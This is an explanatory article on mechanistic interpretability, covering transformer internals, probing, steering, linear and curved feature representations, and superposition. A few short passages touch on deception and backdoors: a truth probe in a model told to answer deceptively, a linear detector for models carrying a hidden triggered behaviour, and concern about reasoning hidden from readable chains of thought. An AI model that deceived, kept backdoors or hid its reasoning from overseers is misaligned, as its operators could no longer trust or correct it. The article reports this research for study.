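# Whether language models can represent their own thoughts: linear features, circuits and motifs as descriptions of what goes on inside a model

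## What happens inside a language model, and what the question asks

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and computes how likely each item in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by repeating this operation. Developers choose the training procedure, which then sets the model's billions of numbers automatically. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

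Researchers describe what happens inside a language model in terms of features, circuits and motifs. A feature is something the model represents, such as a sentence being in French. A circuit is a set of features linked by cause and effect, and a motif is a pattern of connection that appears in many circuits. How far these terms can describe what a model "thinks", and whether a model can represent its own thoughts, depend a good deal on how the network computes.

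### From text to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words and punctuation marks. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For each one, the model stores a vector, or list of numbers, which has 1,600 entries in the largest version of GPT-2. The text enters the network as a row of these vectors, one for each position.

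Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use the sentence opening "A report about the Impressionists", after which a competent model prefers "has" to "have". The preference takes some work, because the nearest noun is plural and the subject is five words back or so, depending on how the text splits into tokens. Everything the model does about it happens in the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. GPT-2's largest version has 48 layers. Each contains an attention block and an MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron"), and each block computes an update and adds it to the stream. If h is the vector before a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step:

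h′ = h + attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. The vector at the end is therefore the original token vector plus the sum of all the updates along the way. An activation, in what follows, is the list of numbers at one layer and one position.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head computes a short vector called a query from the vector at the current position, and a key from the vector at that position and at every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets; the weights add up to one. The head also computes a third vector, the value, at each of these positions. It takes the weighted sum of the values and adds a transformed version of it to the stream. A head whose queries match the keys of grammatical subjects would put most of its weight on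 "report" and so bring the information "singular" to the position where the model has to predict the verb.

The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, usually producing several times as many numbers as went in, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Each result is the activation of one neuron. Every neuron has a fixed output vector, and the MLP adds up these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. A neuron can be pictured as a detector that pushes the stream in a set direction when a certain pattern is present in it. Barez and colleagues summarise the division of labour as attention routing information across positions while MLPs transform it and often supply facts, though this is only a tendency.

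After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix. The product is one score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities, the system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Because the final vector is a sum, a researcher can split a logit into the contributions of the individual heads and MLPs, and ask which of them pushed "has" above "have". (The rescaling step complicates this a little. For a given input one can treat it as a fixed factor.)

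### Silent computation and written reasoning

A forward pass is one run of the network, from tokens to logits. Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones, so a result computed near the top can reach the lower layers only if the model writes it out as a token. This is why models that solve hard problems write long intermediate notes, called a chain of thought, which carry results from one pass to the next.

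*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes the limit precise by defining opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of elementary operations that a model can carry out between one interpretable point, such as a token, and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, it calculates upper bounds of 4,490 steps for the smallest version examined and 11,662 for the largest. A single addition or multiplication counts as a step, and a forward pass does far more computation in parallel than in sequence. The bounds are also not evidence that the models use all of the available depth for anything like reasoning.

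Writing out reasoning makes a large practical difference. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports that open-weight reasoning models drop to baseline accuracy without their chain of thought when a problem needs many steps in sequence. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most of the capability gains since GPT-4 to written-out reasoning rather than to more reasoning within a forward pass.

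The boundary can move, however. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a new technique in OpenAI's Astra model. According to *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), the report's anonymous source identified it as "recurrent depth", in which the vectors go through the same layers more than once before the model produces a token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny this and replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

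A model's written reasoning is not a full record of the computation behind it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply." As the model counted to five, their method for turning activations into words found "halfway" and "done" in its middle layers, though neither word appears in the prompt or the answer. The inside of a model is worth describing because it contains unwritten content like this.

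### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers have two basic ways to study such content. They can read activations without changing the computation, or change activations and observe the effect on the output.

The most common tool for reading activations is the probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict some property from them. To test whether a model's activations distinguish singular from plural subjects, a researcher runs the model on many sentences of both kinds, stores one layer's activation h at the last position of each sentence, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that the sign of w·h + b separates the two groups. If the probe also separates new sentences, the property is decodable from that layer. Because a flexible enough classifier can also succeed by memorising noise, Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes and a control task, in which the same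 kind of probe has to learn random labels. The relevant measure is how far the probe's accuracy exceeds the accuracy on the control task.

The logit lens needs no training. In *interpreting GPT*, a post from 2020, a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist took activations from the middle of GPT-2 and multiplied them by the unembedding matrix, as if the network had stopped there. The results often made sense as early guesses. After "GPT-3, an", middle layers favoured "enormous" or "massive". After "We train GPT-3, an aut", middle layers favoured "oreceptor" and later layers favoured "oregressive". In another text, the correct next word was a repeat of "plasma", and it became the top guess only in the very last layers. The model must have kept some trace of the word all along, but the lens did not show it.

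That gap arises because the logit lens assumes that middle layers store information in the format the output step requires, which they may not always do. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) found the method unreliable on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and trained a small translation step for each layer to correct for the difference.

Researchers intervene on activations in three standard ways. Steering adds a chosen vector to an activation, so that h becomes h + αv, where v might be the difference between typical "plural" and "singular" activations and α sets the strength. Ablation removes something from an activation, such as its component along a direction w. If w has length one, this means replacing h with h − (h·w)w. Patching copies all or part of an activation from one run into another. For example, while the model runs on "A report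 about the Impressionists", a researcher could insert the activation from the same place in "Some reports about the Impressionists". If the output then shifts from "has" towards "have", the inserted activation contained information about grammatical number that the later layers use.

### Readable is not the same as used

A probe can succeed by reading something the model does not use. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) observed that early work had largely assumed that a model relies on what a probe finds. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses a very small example to show why a probe's success does not establish this. Suppose that a model stores a fact y in two coordinates, so that h = (y, y), where y is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. Suppose also that the later layers use only the second coordinate to choose the verb. A probe may well read only the first coordinate,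 and it will then be right every time even though that coordinate has no influence on the verb.

Ablating a coordinate tests only the copy of the information stored there. In this example, the model still picks the right verb when the first coordinate is set to zero. This doesn't show that the model can do without the subject's number, because a copy survives in the second coordinate. If the later layers had used the first coordinate instead, the model would have picked the wrong verb even though the subject's number was still in the activation, where a newly trained probe could find it.

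Jiang found the same thing in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets nest. After Jiang removed a probe's direction, a new probe did as well as the old one (in one case 0.988 against 0.987). Jiang then kept fitting probes and deleting their directions until no linear probe beat chance. When all the directions found this way were deleted, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy, compared with under 3% when the same number of random directions were deleted. Some representations that had seemed to have no effect were therefore responsible for most of the models' performance on the task. The method still misses information that linear probes can't read.

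In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in a full-sized chat model, Google's Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, split its activations into thousands of learned directions, and ranked the directions by how closely they line up with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. The two top-16 lists shared two directions. Ablating directions that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Ablating directions that ranked high mainly for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. The experiment covered only one model and one task, and on held-out statements the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. The ablation also didn't make the model honest, since nearly all the flips went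 from "True" to "False" regardless of the facts.

A model can also use information that a probe can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count the objects in a picture. In the middle layers, the activations at the objects' positions affect the answer, although a probe can barely read the count from them. In the final layer, a probe can read the count accurately from the activations at those positions, but changing them does not affect the answer.

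Reading a model's internal states can still be useful. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models with a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger sets off. A simple linear detector ranked triggered inputs above normal ones more than 99% of the time. That is enough for an alarm, but a claim about what a model thinks also needs evidence that the detected state affects what the model goes on to do, since a state with no such effect is hardly a thought in any useful sense.

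### Which vocabulary, and about what?

So far, "the model represents the subject as singular" has been a loose way of speaking. An exact version has to say what in the network does the representing. It could be a single neuron, a direction in the space of activations (as the linear representation hypothesis holds), or a more complicated shape. Explaining the verb might require a whole circuit. These are competing ways to describe a model's internal states, and the kind of evidence just described decides between them. Barez and colleagues include both parts of that evidence in their definition of a feature, which must predict the presence of a concept and be causally relevant to it.

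A model could know its own thoughts only through states that represent the model itself. A state that tracks whether a subject is singular or plural represents a fact about the text, while one that registered "the plural feature is active in me now" would be about the model. A complete and accurate catalogue of a model's features might contain no states of this kind. Asking the model whether it has them does not settle the question, because a network trained on countless human descriptions of inner life can produce more without consulting anything inside itself. Introspection here requires a report to depend on the state it describes. Some researchers expect models to have an advantage in interpreting themselves, through access to internal variables that outside observers cannot reliably recover from behaviour. Barez and colleagues call this the privileged access hypothesis and count it among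 the field's assumptions that still lack rigorous proof.

"Thought" here is a functional term for a state that carries certain information and has certain effects on what the model does. Functional evidence leaves open whether any conscious experience accompanies such a state.

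## Features as directions in activation space, and features that are curved

The simplest proposal is that a model represents a feature as a direction in activation space. A feature such as "the subject is plural" would correspond to a vector v of length one, and the dot product h·v would give the feature's strength in an activation h. Suppose activations had only two entries, with h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). The feature's strength is then 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Adding 3v changes the activation to (3.8, 3.4) and raises the strength to 5.0. Subtracting 2v from the original gives (0.8, −0.6) and a strength of 0, which removes the feature. The dot product with the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) is −1.0 in all three cases. A researcher could therefore strengthen or weaken this feature without changing anything the model stores in perpendicular directions, which is a large part of the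 idea's appeal.

The example uses v for both reading and writing, but a real model may need a different vector for each. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that probes and steering vectors respond differently to a change of coordinates, although both are lists of numbers of the same length. A second model could store the same information with the first entry doubled, and its later layers could compensate so that the two models always give the same output. Its activation would then be (4, 1). The steering vector would have to become (1.2, 0.8) to have the same effect as before, while the probe would have to become (0.3, 0.8) to still read 2.0. Using the new steering vector as a probe would give 5.6.

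Yao and colleagues find that the phrase "a single refusal direction", in a study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues, covers two somewhat different findings. One experiment added a vector at its full length, and another removed everything along the vector's direction. Both interventions worked, but the vector's length matters only for adding it.

### From word analogies to a hypothesis

The idea that features are directions is older than the transformer. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that in the word vectors of an earlier type of language model, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". The shared difference acts as a gender vector, and subtracting it from "king" gives a vector near "queen".

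How well vector offsets captured relations between words depended on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014. The questions have the form "a is to b as c is to what?", and the answer is the word whose vector lies closest in angle to b − a + c. GloVe scored 75% on the usual questions but under 30% on a larger benchmark from 2016. The offsets held for only some relations, and those relations happened to be overrepresented in the early tests.

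According to the linear subspace hypothesis, which *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) takes from 2016 work, all of a model's information about a concept such as grammatical number lies in one flat subspace (a line or plane through the origin, or a higher-dimensional equivalent). In 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, gave the idea its current form, the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. An activation is then a sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is a feature's direction and each x its strength. Lee and colleagues counted five papers that had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2022, including a 1976 study of people's mental number line, and 447 in 2025 alone.

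The 2022 wording leaves open whether every feature is a direction. In the post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024), an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, separated a weak form, in which models represent some features as directions, from a strong form, in which they represent all features that way. Smith thought the weak form well supported and the strong form "much more speculative". In a later review of the post, Smith wished the title had said "is wrong", but the hypothesis it names also includes the claim that each direction has one understandable meaning. Smith objected to that claim partly because it leads to a regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature comes to mean the concept.

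Park and colleagues divided the hypothesis differently, starting from pairs of words that differ in a single concept, such as "king" and "queen":

- In the subspace form, the differences within all such pairs lie in one shared subspace, which for a two-valued concept is a line.
- In the measurement form, a linear probe can read the concept.
- In the intervention form, adding a vector changes the concept. The vector should leave unrelated concepts alone, so that switching the output from English to French does not also switch "king" to "queen".

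Their main theoretical result is that the three forms coincide if lengths and angles are measured with a suitable inner product, which they call the causal inner product. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates this as a change of coordinates. A matrix A transforms the output token vectors and its inverse transpose transforms the context vector, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The doubling and halving in the example above is a simple case of this.

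However, the theory describes a model as a softmax over the products of a context vector and the token vectors, which is true only of the last layer, immediately before the unembedding. As Lee and colleagues observe, experiments tend to find the clearest directions in earlier layers. One study of six behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, found that probes and steering worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Nobody has a good explanation for this. Lee and colleagues also discount one piece of evidence for the theory, that unrelated concepts have vectors at right angles, because random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles too.

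### Black and white, mine and yours

The best-known example of a test for linearity going wrong involves a small model that plays the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of legal moves, with no information about the board or the rules. They tried to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the model's activations. Linear probes did poorly and non-linear ones did well, so the model seemed to represent the board non-linearly.

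In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead asked whether the disc on a square belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

| Probe | Lowest accuracy across layers | Highest accuracy across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear: black, white or empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
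| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always guessing a square's most common state at that point in the game gives 61.8% accuracy, so the linear probe for colour had learned almost nothing at its worst.

The gap arises because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. If m is +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and t is +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, then a disc is black when m × t = +1. No weighted sum of m and t can reproduce that product, so a linear probe for colour fails on games that mix the two players' turns, even if m and t are both perfectly readable. On Black's turns alone, the probe would have succeeded, because "mine" and "black" are then the same. The original experiment probed for colour, a feature that is natural for people but awkward for a network that has to find a legal move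 for whoever plays next.

Nanda and colleagues also checked that the model uses these directions. They added the "mine", "yours" or "empty" vector for one square to the residual stream at every layer, then compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. For flipped discs, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as the 0.12 achieved by a more complex non-linear method. From around the middle of the game, the model often represents the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the complete board, so it probably uses shortcuts as well as these directions. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board.

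The Othello probes failed because of the choice of feature, and GloVe's scores fell sharply when the test questions changed. Lee and colleagues conclude from such cases that "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not a well-formed question. The weak form, that some features are represented linearly, cannot be refuted, because a defender can say that any counterexample is not one of those features. They propose that a claim of linearity should name a model, a location in it, a feature and a set of data. The feature is then linearly represented if, for some matrix W and constant b, Wh + b predicts it from the activation h with an average error over those data below a tolerance fixed in advance. The claim that the model uses the representation is separate and has to be tested with an intervention.

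Linearity, stated this way, can hold in some cases and not in others. Lee and colleagues cite work by Merullo and colleagues on two open models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B. In these models, a linear map led from a country to its capital, but none led from a company to its chief executive. The linear relations were those whose terms often appear together in the training data.

### Steering that does not work

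Adding a steering vector for a behaviour to a model's activations often does not reliably increase the behaviour, although it should if the model represents the behaviour as a direction. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested steering vectors in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each vector was the average difference between the activations for an answer that shows the behaviour and for one that does not. The vectors usually increased the behaviour on average, but the effect varied between questions and on some questions they reduced it, while some behaviours hardly changed at all.

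Braun found that a vector tends to work better when the individual differences point in nearly the same direction as their average, and when the positive and negative examples separate cleanly along the line between their two means. When neither is the case, a single direction is a poor summary of what distinguishes the examples. Braun's explanation is that the model represents those behaviours non-linearly.

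That explanation is plausible but not the only one. The differences would also be inconsistent if the set of questions mixed several behaviours under one label, even if each behaviour had a good direction of its own. Braun tried seven ways of wording the prompts. For the same behaviour, they gave vectors that pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well. They also tended to fail on the same behaviours, so bad wording is unlikely to be the cause. It is also hard to say that a behaviour has a single direction when several different ones work. In the discussion under Smith's post, a researcher who had co-written an earlier large evaluation of steering concluded that the many failures were weak evidence against the strong form, and not rigorous.

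### Days on a circle

Features whose shape researchers have found provide better evidence against the strong form. Any two features can be grouped and called one two-dimensional feature, so Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, first define when a feature needs more than one dimension. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into parts that vary independently, such as latitude and longitude, or parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog with one direction for each breed. A circle cannot be split in either way. If a point on it has coordinates (cos θ, sin θ), knowing that the first is 1 fixes the second at 0, and rotating the circle does not help because it looks the same from every angle.

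To search for such features, Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into directions from a large dictionary. They grouped directions that lie close together and looked at the shape each group traces out. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each appeared in order around a circle. For GPT-2's weekdays, the two coordinates shared at least 0.95 bits of information under every rotation, whereas independent coordinates would share none.

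A circle is convenient for calendar arithmetic. Seven days divide it into steps of 360 ÷ 7 ≈ 51.4 degrees, so "three days later" is a rotation by 154.3 degrees. Rotating a point (x, y) by an angle φ gives

x′ = x cos φ − y sin φ

y′ = x sin φ + y cos φ

If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), adding three days is a rotation of 154.3 degrees. This rotation takes Monday to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), and Friday from 205.7 degrees to 360, which is Monday again. If the days were numbered from 0 to 6 on a straight line, Friday plus three days would be 7, which doesn't correspond to any day, so the model would need another step to convert 7 to 0.

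Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle by asking questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, Mistral got 125 of 144 right and Llama got 143. Neither model could do the same sums when they were written as plain modular arithmetic. The researchers then replaced the activation at the starting day with one that had a different day's position on the circle and average values for everything else. In the early layers, this moved the answer almost as far as copying in the other day's entire activation. They also tried points off the circle, and Mistral's answer depended on the angle.

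These interventions show that the models get the starting day from its position on the circle, but they do not by themselves show that later layers carry out a rotation. A model can have the circles and still do barely better than guessing. GPT-2 has them, and it got 8 of 49 weekday questions right, where guessing would give 7.

### Numbers and character counts

Representations of numbers have a more complicated shape. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) fitted the activations for a number a in three mid-sized models with a matrix multiplied by nine quantities: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this a generalised helix, because moving around a circle while advancing along a line traces a spiral. The numbers 7, 17, 27 and 37 fall at the same point on the circle with period 10, so that circle encodes the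 last digit. Period 2 separates odd from even, and period 100 gives the rough size.

To test the fit, they gave GPT-J an addition problem with the wrong first number, inserted the helix's version of the right number, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. The helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the full activation and 6.13 for a general-purpose compression to the same number of dimensions. They argue that the model adds by combining such rotations, much as with the weekdays. The helix did worse than the general-purpose compression on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so GPT-J's representation of numbers has some structure that the helix leaves out.

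In one case, it is fairly clear why a model would represent a quantity along a curve when it could have used a straight line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, not an image of the page, so it has to track how many characters the current line already contains. A linear probe predicts this count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985, where 1 is perfect). The count is therefore linearly represented under Lee and colleagues' proposed definition, for any reasonable tolerance.

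However, when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. Such a curve is a feature manifold, a shape in activation space that arranges a variable's values in order. Replacing the activations in only those six dimensions with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the dimensions seriously harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

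One of the two reasons they give for the bend is that it keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable. On a line, the counts would have to be spaced far enough apart that noise didn't blur them together, so the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and the rescaling between layers would compress the differences. A curve through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart while all the vectors stay similar in length. Giving each count its own dimension would also work, but would take 150 dimensions.

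The other reason is that the model must compare the count with the width of the line, and attention compares two vectors by their dot product. If each were a single number, the dot product would be their product. A count of 45 would then score 2,250 for a line of 50 characters and 4,500 for a line of 100, so the score would be higher when there is more room left. The dot product of two points on a circle of radius 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is highest when the points match. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate the curve for the count relative to the curve for the width, with a small offset, so that the two match just before the line is full.

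Later in the network, the geometry becomes nearly flat again. The number of characters remaining and the length of the likely next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and a flat boundary separates cases where the word fits from cases where it does not. On real text, this boundary ranked a true line break above a non-break 91% of the time. A model can thus represent a quantity on a curve where it compares values and in a nearly linear form where it makes a decision. This is another reason to specify the layer when claiming that a representation is linear.

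*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) extends the work on counting curves to several other tasks and to models with public weights.

### Refuted or extended?

Engels and colleagues present the circles as evidence against the claim that all representations lie along one-dimensional lines, and Kantamneni and Tegmark view the helix the same way. The linear representation hypothesis is false if it includes that claim.

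Chris Olah, who helped word the 2022 definition, replied in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that one-dimensionality was never the important part. He concedes that the original definition combined two ideas, and he keeps the one about addition and scaling. On this account, a representation is linear if different features combine by adding their vectors and a longer vector means more of the same feature. A circle can satisfy both conditions. GPT-2's weekdays satisfy them fairly well because they vary mainly in overall intensity. Intensity sets the circle's radius, so the full shape is more like a cone, with each day a ray from the tip. A probe for Wednesday finds Wednesday's ray, and existing methods work much as before. Engels and colleagues accept this in a footnote and say that their features are linear in the sense that they lie in a small flat subspace.

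The days of the week are more naturally described as one curved feature than as seven separate directions if the points between them also have meaning. Engels and colleagues found that they do in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" falls on the side of Monday nearer to Tuesday. A list of seven directions would leave out both these intermediate points and the order of the days.

The extended hypothesis is wrong in at least one known case. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat up to nine random symbols. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time into a single vector. The smallest networks stored the symbols on top of one another at different scales, much like the digits of a decimal number: 3 and 7 become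 3.7, and changing the second symbol to 5 means subtracting 0.7 and adding 0.5. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations, because the symbols form concentric layers. In a network with 64 hidden units, swapping a symbol by exchanging a linear subspace never worked, while swapping it at the right scale worked 87% of the time. A longer vector means the same symbol at a different place in the sequence, rather than more of that symbol, which breaks Olah's condition on scaling.

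The onions are debatable evidence because the networks were tiny and were not transformers. With 1,024 units, exchanging a linear subspace worked every time, so networks may use the layered code only when they have too few units for a linear one. No one has shown anything comparable for a major feature of a large language model. The extended hypothesis fits the circles and most of what researchers have found in transformers, but it rules out much less than the original did. In the discussion of the post, Smith described it as "a common move" to rescue the hypothesis by making the definition of "feature" vaguer, which he said can always be done.

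### The geometry of 2026

Research in 2026 has focused more on where the shapes come from and whether they are useful than on what to call the hypothesis. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace the shapes to the training text. How often two months appear together depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. The natural coordinates for a table of co-occurrences with this symmetry are sines and cosines, and the pair that completes one cycle per year places the twelve months on a circle. Karkada and colleagues prove that the symmetry governs the geometry in simple word-vector models, and find that their predictions match large language models. The circle remains even after they remove every sentence that mentions two months, because the use of other words also varies with the time of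 year.

In May 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire made such shapes the subject of a research programme with *The World Inside Neural Networks*. It calls the subject neural geometry. The examples in Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) include the tree of life in models of genomes and a surface for colours.

The most direct test of whether the curves matter is a steering experiment in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took Llama 3.1 8B's average activation for each day of the week and drew a smooth curve through the seven points. They then moved the model's activation from one day to another in small steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the model's answer shifted from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn. Along the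 straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, which the researchers call teleportation. In some of their tasks, unrelated words also became more likely than any answer of the right kind partway along the straight line.

The geometry of a circle suggests why. Monday and Thursday are 154.3 degrees apart, so the midpoint of the straight line between them is less than a quarter of the radius from the centre. That region doesn't represent any particular day, and the model's activations rarely fall there without intervention. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how much the model's outputs along each path differed from its normal outputs.

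| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also ran the test in reverse, specifying a smooth series of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it, without using the curve in the search. For weekdays, the resulting path followed the curve fairly closely (R² = 0.77, against 0.42 for a straight line). For ages, the match was weaker (0.47 against 0.24). Steering along the curve and steering along a straight line end at the same point, so the curve adds little if the goal is only to turn Monday into Thursday. It matters for the values in between, and perhaps for steering that stops partway, as adding a vector of arbitrary strength usually does.

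*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports similarly smooth changes for colours and temperatures, and treats curved representations as common in language models. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds curved representations in a model's estimates of a numerical distribution. A probe can read the mean locally, although the whole representation curves considerably.

These results all concern variables whose order someone knew in advance. To draw the curve for weekdays, researchers need to know that there are seven and which activations belong to which day. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the approach takes researchers a lot of time and becomes difficult for concepts that are hard to put on a scale. Nobody knows what the equivalent curve for honesty or refusal would be, or whether there is one. Engels and colleagues did search without a list of concepts, and found three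 clear circles, for days, months and years, among 1,000 groups of directions in GPT-2. They could not tell whether the other groups contained few such features or they had failed to recognise them.

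## Superposition and learned dictionaries of features

According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than their activations have dimensions by giving features directions that overlap slightly. The residual stream of the largest GPT-2 has 1,600 dimensions, so it contains at most 1,600 directions at right angles to one another, and text involves far more than 1,600 things worth keeping track of. Allowing a small overlap makes many more directions available, and for any fixed amount of overlap, their number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

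The hypothesis would also explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons have to take part in several features, but researchers who study individual neurons disagree about how common this is.

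### Three features in a plane

The smallest useful example has three features, A, B and C, in two dimensions. Their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5.

If only A is active, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, the function that turns negative numbers into zero, changes these to 1, 0 and 0, which match the features' true strengths. If A and B are both active at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU removes the −1 but leaves A and B at half their true strength. A neuron that reads only A's direction gives the same output here as when A is active alone at strength 0.5. If all three features are active at strength 1, their vectors cancel and all three dot products are 0.

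Whether the arrangement is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the three features are active together. If each is independently active on 1% of inputs, only one is active in 99% of the cases where any are. If each were independently active on half of all inputs, two or more would be active in 57% of such cases. Superposition works for sparse features, meaning ones that are rarely active.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues found that training produces such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions,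 and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. They thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from models this simple.

### How many features fit in a layer

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculate how far superposition can go if later layers have to read each feature with a dot product. Suppose that at most k of m features are active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1, and that every reading must be within ε of the truth. If each direction overlaps every other by less than ε/k, the active features together disturb any reading by less than ε. Randomly chosen directions meet this condition when the number of dimensions d is large enough, and for a fixed ε the required d grows in proportion to

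k² log m

The researchers also prove that no other arrangement can do much better, because the number of dimensions d must grow at least in proportion to (k² / log k) × log(m/k), where m is the number of features and k is the number active at once. Doubling d therefore roughly squares the number of features that fit, while doubling k requires about four times as many dimensions.

A decoder that can use any calculation needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions. However, the standard method solves an optimisation problem for every activation, which is far more computation than one layer of a network can do. For features that are either on or off, Garg and colleagues prove that adding a bias and a ReLU to each linear probe doesn't substantially raise the capacity.

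They also find that the directions for different features need not be nearly perpendicular, as long as the vector that writes each feature is nearly perpendicular to the vectors that read the others. For example, the vectors that write "cat" and "happy" can overlap a good deal if the vector that reads each feature is nearly perpendicular to the vector that writes the other.

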